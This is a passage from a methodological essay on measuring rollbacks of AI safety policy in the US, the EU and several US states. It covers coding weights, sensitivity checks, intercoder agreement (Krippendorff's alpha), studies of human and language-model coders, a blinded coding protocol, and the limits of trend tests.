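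The American total of −0.75 leaves out the three testing agreements, and coders have to decide whether to include them. Including them gives −2.0 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1.0 = 0, which puts American stringency back where it started. This is a coincidence of the weights, because the eight new voluntary provisions (three agreements, one access arrangement and four promises in the accord) exactly offset the loss of 2.0 when each is worth 2.0 ÷ 8 = 0.25, the weight the codebook happens to give them. Reporting this as a full recovery would be a mistake, since the sum omits two loosenings that have no assigned size and may count some of the access twice.

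### Changing one choice at a time

The next table starts from the American total without the agreements and changes one choice per row. Each figure is the difference from 19 January 2025.

| Choice | Low point | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook weights, rules on the books | −2.0 | −0.75 |
| Testing agreements included | −2.0 | 0 |
| Accord counted as one promise | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Voluntary arrangements count for nothing | −2.0 | −2.0 |
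| Voluntary arrangements weigh as much as agency duties | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Application dates instead of signature dates | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Whole documents, one point each | −1 | +1 |
| Binding duties on companies only | 0 | 0 |
| Framing added to stringency | −4.0 | −0.75 |

The first fall is the most robust result, since it appears in every row except one. The exception counts only binding duties on companies and gives a flat line, because no continuing duty of that kind was in force in January 2025. A coder who treats Biden's two reporting instructions as duties on companies gets minus 2.0 instead, with no recovery.

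The present level is much less certain. Whether it is positive or negative depends on how much weight a promise gets, and no evidence yet settles that. The document count is the least trustworthy row. It falls by one when an order is removed in January 2025, stays the same in April when two memos replace two others, then rises with the June order and the accord. The line therefore ends higher than it began, even though companies and agencies have lost legal duties.

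The choice of date matters more for the low point. If policies are dated by signature, the United States is at its lowest level from January 2025 to June 2026. If they are dated by application, the low point is deeper and shorter, from April 2025 to April 2026, because of the gap in the safeguards for government AI.

Dropping framing doesn't change the American and European stringency figures, but it removes the UK's only scored entry. Adding framing to stringency doesn't change the American total today, because the accord and the October guidance cancelled the two earlier entries. But it doubles the American low point, so a researcher who combined the two in 2025 would have reported a fall twice as large as the change in the rules.

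For the EU, the choice of measure affects the result more than the weights do. Since January 2025, rules on the books are up by 2 from the AI Act's starting level and rules in application are up by 18, while the gap against the earlier schedule is minus 8. Counting whole documents adds 1, for the law that delayed the schedule. Treating each block of eight high-risk duties as one provision shrinks the gap to minus 1. Signature and entry into force fell in the same month, so a monthly series is the same with either date.

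### A list of reversals can only go down

The timeline began with three cases that people already called rollbacks. Keeping only such events biases the series in the opposite direction from a count of AI laws. Every entry is zero or negative, so the line can never rise, even in a year when parliaments pass ten strict safety laws.

The 2026 entries in the table above avoid this problem only because the codebook follows each measure after its reversal. Entire measures that started elsewhere are still missing. Eight more events, chosen because they point in different directions, give a rough idea of how including such measures would change the results.

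| Date | Event | Stringency entry |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | Canada's Parliament is prorogued, which ends the bill containing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Minus |
| 13 May 2025 | US Commerce Department announces the withdrawal of a rule on exports of AI chips | −2 if the rule counts as safety |
| August 2025 | Illinois bars companies from offering AI in place of a licensed therapist | +1 |
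| August 2025 | Colorado delays its 2024 AI law | 5 duty-months for each company duty |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | +4 |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | 0 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | +2 |
| No date | UK government does not introduce its promised bill on the most powerful models | Minus |

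California's four points are for requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a model, notify the state of serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. These duties have applied since 1 January 2026. New York's two points, for a published safety plan and for incident reports, are a low count. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027, so a series that counts only rules that already apply would not include them yet.

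Four events are coded as down, three as up and one as zero. A coder who kept only the rollbacks would get a series of four steps down. Including the other four events makes the direction unclear, although eight hand-picked events are still not a representative sample of world policy.

Coders could disagree about several entries, and the choice with the largest effect is whether to include the chip rule. The Biden administration issued this rule in its last week, and it would have required licences for exporting advanced chips to most countries and for exporting the weights of the most capable closed models. A coder who thinks the rule was meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile states would count it as a safety measure, while one who sees it as a way to compete with China would leave it out. Including it lowers the American low point from minus 2.0 to minus 4.0 and the present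 level from minus 0.75 to minus 2.75. It has no effect in a series of rules in application, because the department dropped the rule two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025.

The Canadian bill died with all the other business before Parliament, so no minister decided that day to abandon AI regulation in particular, and some coders would enter 0 with a note. The British promise dates from the King's Speech of July 2024, and ministers had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. Colorado's law targets discrimination by algorithms, so on a strict reading it isn't AI safety policy. The EU's high-risk rules cover some of the same ground, but the series includes them because the AI Act names safety among its purposes. A second Colorado law, passed in 2025, moved the first one's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and any further delay counts from the later date.

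The December 2025 order is not a reversal under the definition used here, because it targets state laws rather than the federal government's own. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money, but it repealed nothing. Its stringency entry stays at 0 until a court strikes down a state law or a state withdraws one, and its framing entry is minus 1.

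### Why federal and state scores don't add up

California's 4 points are twice what the federal government lost in January 2025. Adding the scores is a poor way to show that the United States as a whole now has stricter rules, though that may be true for developers of the most advanced models.

The same few companies face both the California and the New York laws, and a safety framework written for California will meet most of New York's requirements. Adding the two laws' scores therefore counts much of the same work twice. If ten more states copied California's text, the total would rise by 40, though the companies would change little about what they do. The state laws bind companies, while the federal losses were mostly duties on federal agencies, which no state can restore. Congress or a court could also cancel the state laws all at once, and adding their scores as if they were independent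 leaves out that risk.

One fix is to plot each level of government as a separate line. Another, for questions about a particular kind of company, is to count each duty once, no matter how many governments impose it. On that count, California and New York together add about 4 instead of 6. Prabhakar and colleagues leave out subnational rules unless an evaluator declares a different scope, which avoids the double counting but would understate American policy since 2025.

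A merged figure can hide large differences between national and provincial policy, and among provinces. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) trained a language model to compare earlier and later Chinese policy paragraphs and ran it on AI-related pairs from 1980 to 2024. They found a change of direction in 9.7 percent of national pairs and 1.6 percent of provincial ones. Provincial rates ranged from 0.5 percent in Jilin to 15.5 percent in Anhui.

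### Measuring whether coders agree

Intercoder agreement is how often independent coders give the same event the same score, corrected for chance. Without this correction, agreement would look high between two coders who label nearly every event "lower", even if they had not read the events.

Krippendorff's alpha makes the correction by comparing two rates of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

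An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two coders label ten events as lower, unchanged or higher. They agree that four are lower, two unchanged and two higher. On the other two, one coder enters "lower" and the other "unchanged", so observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20.

To get the expected rate of disagreement, we pool all 20 labels: 10 lower, 6 unchanged and 4 higher. The chance that two labels drawn at random match is (10 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 3) ÷ (20 × 19) = 132 ÷ 380, or about 0.35, so the chance that they differ is 0.65. With an observed rate of 0.20, alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.65 = 0.69.

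Suppose the same coders label a list made only of rollbacks. They again agree on eight events out of ten, but this time all eight are "lower". Of their 20 labels, 18 are "lower" and 2 are "unchanged", so two labels drawn at random differ only 18.9 percent of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.189, or about minus 0.06. By this measure the coders did no better than chance, although they agreed as often as before. A one-sided list therefore distorts the reliability check as well as the trend.

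This form of alpha treats all disagreements alike. The ordinal version is better for directions because it penalises a disagreement between "lower" and "higher" more heavily than one between "lower" and "unchanged".

Under Krippendorff's cutoffs, which are the usual ones, an alpha of 0.80 or above is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies these cutoffs to 46 models. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) uses more generous bands for Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two coders, and calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". All these cutoffs are conventions, and they are easy to cross with only ten events. Settling one of the two disagreements in the mixed list would raise alpha from 0.69 to about 0.84.

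### How well people do it

The study by Chang and colleagues comes closest to coding reversals. They built a set of 1,000 pairs of Chinese policy paragraphs, each with an earlier and a later text. An expert first decides whether both texts govern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one.

A second expert labelled 119 of the pairs without seeing the first set of labels. The two coders who worked under the final codebook agreed on whether a pair was related in 88 percent of cases (kappa 0.73) and on the full label in 76 percent (kappa 0.53). Outright reversals were the easiest change to recognise, because the new document usually cites the one it repeals. The coders often disagreed on finer distinctions. Of the 20 pairs that both labelled as continuing, broadening or narrowing a policy, they gave the same label to only 7.

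For the three cases, this suggests that almost anyone would code Trump's rescission as a withdrawal. A second coder would be most likely to disagree about the EU law's softer AI literacy duty and its narrower definition of "safety component".

Deciding which actions belonged to AI safety policy was as hard as coding their direction. Each coder agreed with an earlier set of labels on this point only about 43 to 45 percent of the time, because the earlier labels were made under a looser instruction about what counted as related. One sentence in a codebook can therefore change the results substantially. The chip rule and the Colorado law are also hard to classify as inside or outside the field.

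Agreement was mixed in other tests with legal texts and AI. When Arnold and colleagues had two teams separately code 21 documents from the AGORA archive, agreement averaged 0.83 across 77 topic codes, with single codes ranging from 0.43 to 1. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable than kappa when labels are rare. Topics are also easier to judge than changes in strictness. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts used a five-point scale to rate how likely excerpts were to comply with articles of the EU AI Act. Even after a training session, their alpha was only 0.651, which is too low for strong conclusions, according to the paper.

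Clearer instructions can greatly improve agreement between coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took coding tasks from 14 political science studies and had three doctoral students label 100 texts from each. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to below zero for emotive rhetoric. For one task with an alpha of 0.27, Nakamura, Tan and Yean rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha rose to 0.64. This was only one task, and the coders had seen the texts before. Still, a codebook for AI reversals would probably benefit from similar revisions, especially for framing, where coders could interpret "moved away from safety" in many ways.

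### Whether a language model can do it

Nakamura and colleagues also gave the same texts and codebooks to 13 language models. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the three students had an average alpha of 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the students. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. The models did worse on the same texts that divided people. On this evidence, a recent model is about as good a second coder as a doctoral student without special training.

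Policy change seems harder for language models to code. In the Chinese study, four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached kappas of only 0.26 to 0.28 against the expert labels when given only a prompt. The best smaller open model got 0.34. After training on the expert labels, a modest open model reached 0.52, about the level of agreement between the two human coders. Newer models may well do better without training, though a score much above human agreement would mean little when the human coders disagree about the right answer.

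The original prompt told the models that about 90 percent of pairs shared a topic. The true figure was 73 percent, and all four leading models then labeled more than 95 percent of pairs as related. Telling human or model coders that a file contains "rollbacks" could easily lead them to over-report reversals in the same way.

Chang and colleagues' labels also fit this codebook badly, because "broadening" covers both more resources and more obligations. Their results for China under Xi Jinping (1,147 broadenings, 86 narrowings and 18 reversals in AI policy) therefore cannot show whether rules became stricter or programmes got more money.

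*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest machine-coded collection of Western AI policy. The collection contains 684 American federal documents up to 20 January 2026, and a model scored each one from 1 to 3 on how fully it covers each of 24 risks. Because the documents include bills that never passed, Hung and colleagues say they measure attention; a repealed order would keep its score.

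The evidence for the scores is thin so far. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team chose the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. According to the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, a systematic validation is still under way, and the models tend to detect coverage wherever a text uses governance-related language. That bias would be a problem when coding reversals, since an order that abolishes testing duties has to mention them. The model also misinterpreted the category "governance failure" so badly that the project discarded the result, although CSET had listed that category among the risks the documents cover most.

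In a study from Japan's AI Safety Institute, *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five AI models compare the UK institute's research agenda with nine other texts, including Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, and rate the similarity from 0 to 5 on 15 activities. Three AI safety researchers did the same for the two American documents. The researchers' scores were mostly within a point of each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average, and the choice of model changed the results substantially. The researchers' agreement is somewhat inflated because all three worked from the same machine-written summaries.

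High agreement does not make a score right, either. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) had three models classify passages in privacy policies. All three agreed 78 percent of the time, which the paper takes as a sign of clear instructions and a manageable task, not of sound legal judgement. Human coders can share a bias too. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared human and machine coding of teachers' messages without knowing which was which, and showed no overall preference (51.5 to 48.5 percent). For several codes, the human coders agreed with one another but the expert preferred the machine's reading. Two coders who both think Biden's order was a good idea could make the same mistake and still get a high alpha.

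### A check that two people could run

Checking the combined series would need two coders who had no part in the scoring and a third person to prepare the texts.

The preparer uses provisions as the unit because there are too few events. The three cases supply about 50 provisions: eight agency duties in the United States, eight voluntary provisions, and 34 duties in the EU. Sixteen of the EU duties are eight duties counted twice, once for each of two groups of systems. The preparer also adds provisions that did not change and some that other governments tightened, so that the coders cannot assume every provision was weakened.

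Next, the preparer removes all dates and the names of presidents, parties, countries and agencies, then shows the old and new wording side by side in random order so that the coders do not know which came first. For each pair, the coders say which text demands more, whom each one binds, and whether both concern the same duty. The preparer works out the direction of change afterwards. The statements of purpose go in a separate pack for coding framing, because a coder who has just read that a text is about "dominance" may judge its duties to be weaker than they are.

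The coders first practise on other texts and discuss their answers. Chang and colleagues used 90 practice pairs and then a 30-pair blind test. AI policy can't easily supply that many, but a dozen practice pairs from another field would expose unclear rules. The coders then work alone and hand in their labels before talking. Running several language models over the same pairs adds little work. People will probably also disagree on the pairs that the models label differently, so a third person should read those.

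The published file should contain both original labels, the final label, and the reason for each change. Averaging out the disagreements would hide which results are fragile. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating bounds by coding every doubtful text one way, then the other. In the ten-event example, this puts the share of events that lowered stringency between 40 and 60 percent. In the combined table, the American framing total is 0, or minus 1 if the second renaming counts as a move away from safety.

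The blinding would be imperfect. Anyone who knows enough to code AI policy will recognise a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and if the preparer rewrote the texts until they were unrecognisable, the preparer's judgement would replace the coders'. Using lawyers from another field as coders might be the best compromise. Bandelow and colleagues propose asking subject experts to rate policy change on several items, and illustrate this with German health policy. Such ratings could supply the sense of scale that the codebook lacks, but experts on AI policy would know whose decisions they were rating.

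### Too few events for a trend test

Even if coders agreed perfectly, the series could not support a statistical test of whether the trend broke in January 2025. Such a test fits one line to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. It needs many reasonably independent observations on each side of the date.

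Plotting the American series by month gives 24 points from January 2025 to December 2026, but the level of policy formally in force changed in only three of those months. Every other point repeats the one before. Software would treat the repeats as evidence and could report a very confident result from three decisions. There are also only about 15 months of history before January 2025, because Biden signed his order in October 2023, and most of that history is the build-up from a single document.

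A simpler test is whether decreases outnumber increases by more than chance would explain. If each were equally likely, four decreases in a row would happen 1 time in 16, so it would take five in a row to meet the usual 1-in-20 standard. The six American stringency entries are three increases and three decreases. Of the seven other events with a direction, four are decreases, and chance would produce at least that many half the time.

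The entries aren't independent either. Several come from what Trump signed on one day, and others come from a single EU regulation. A researcher who tests for a break in January 2025 has also picked that date after seeing that something happened then, and testing at a date chosen this way will find a break far too often.

Knill and colleagues had 27 years of clean air rules from 24 countries. A dataset on AI policy could reach a useful size sooner if several teams scored twenty or thirty governments with the same codebook, including governments that reversed nothing. Until then, researchers can honestly report only the dated list of reversals, the range of results that different coding choices give, and the coders' disagreements.
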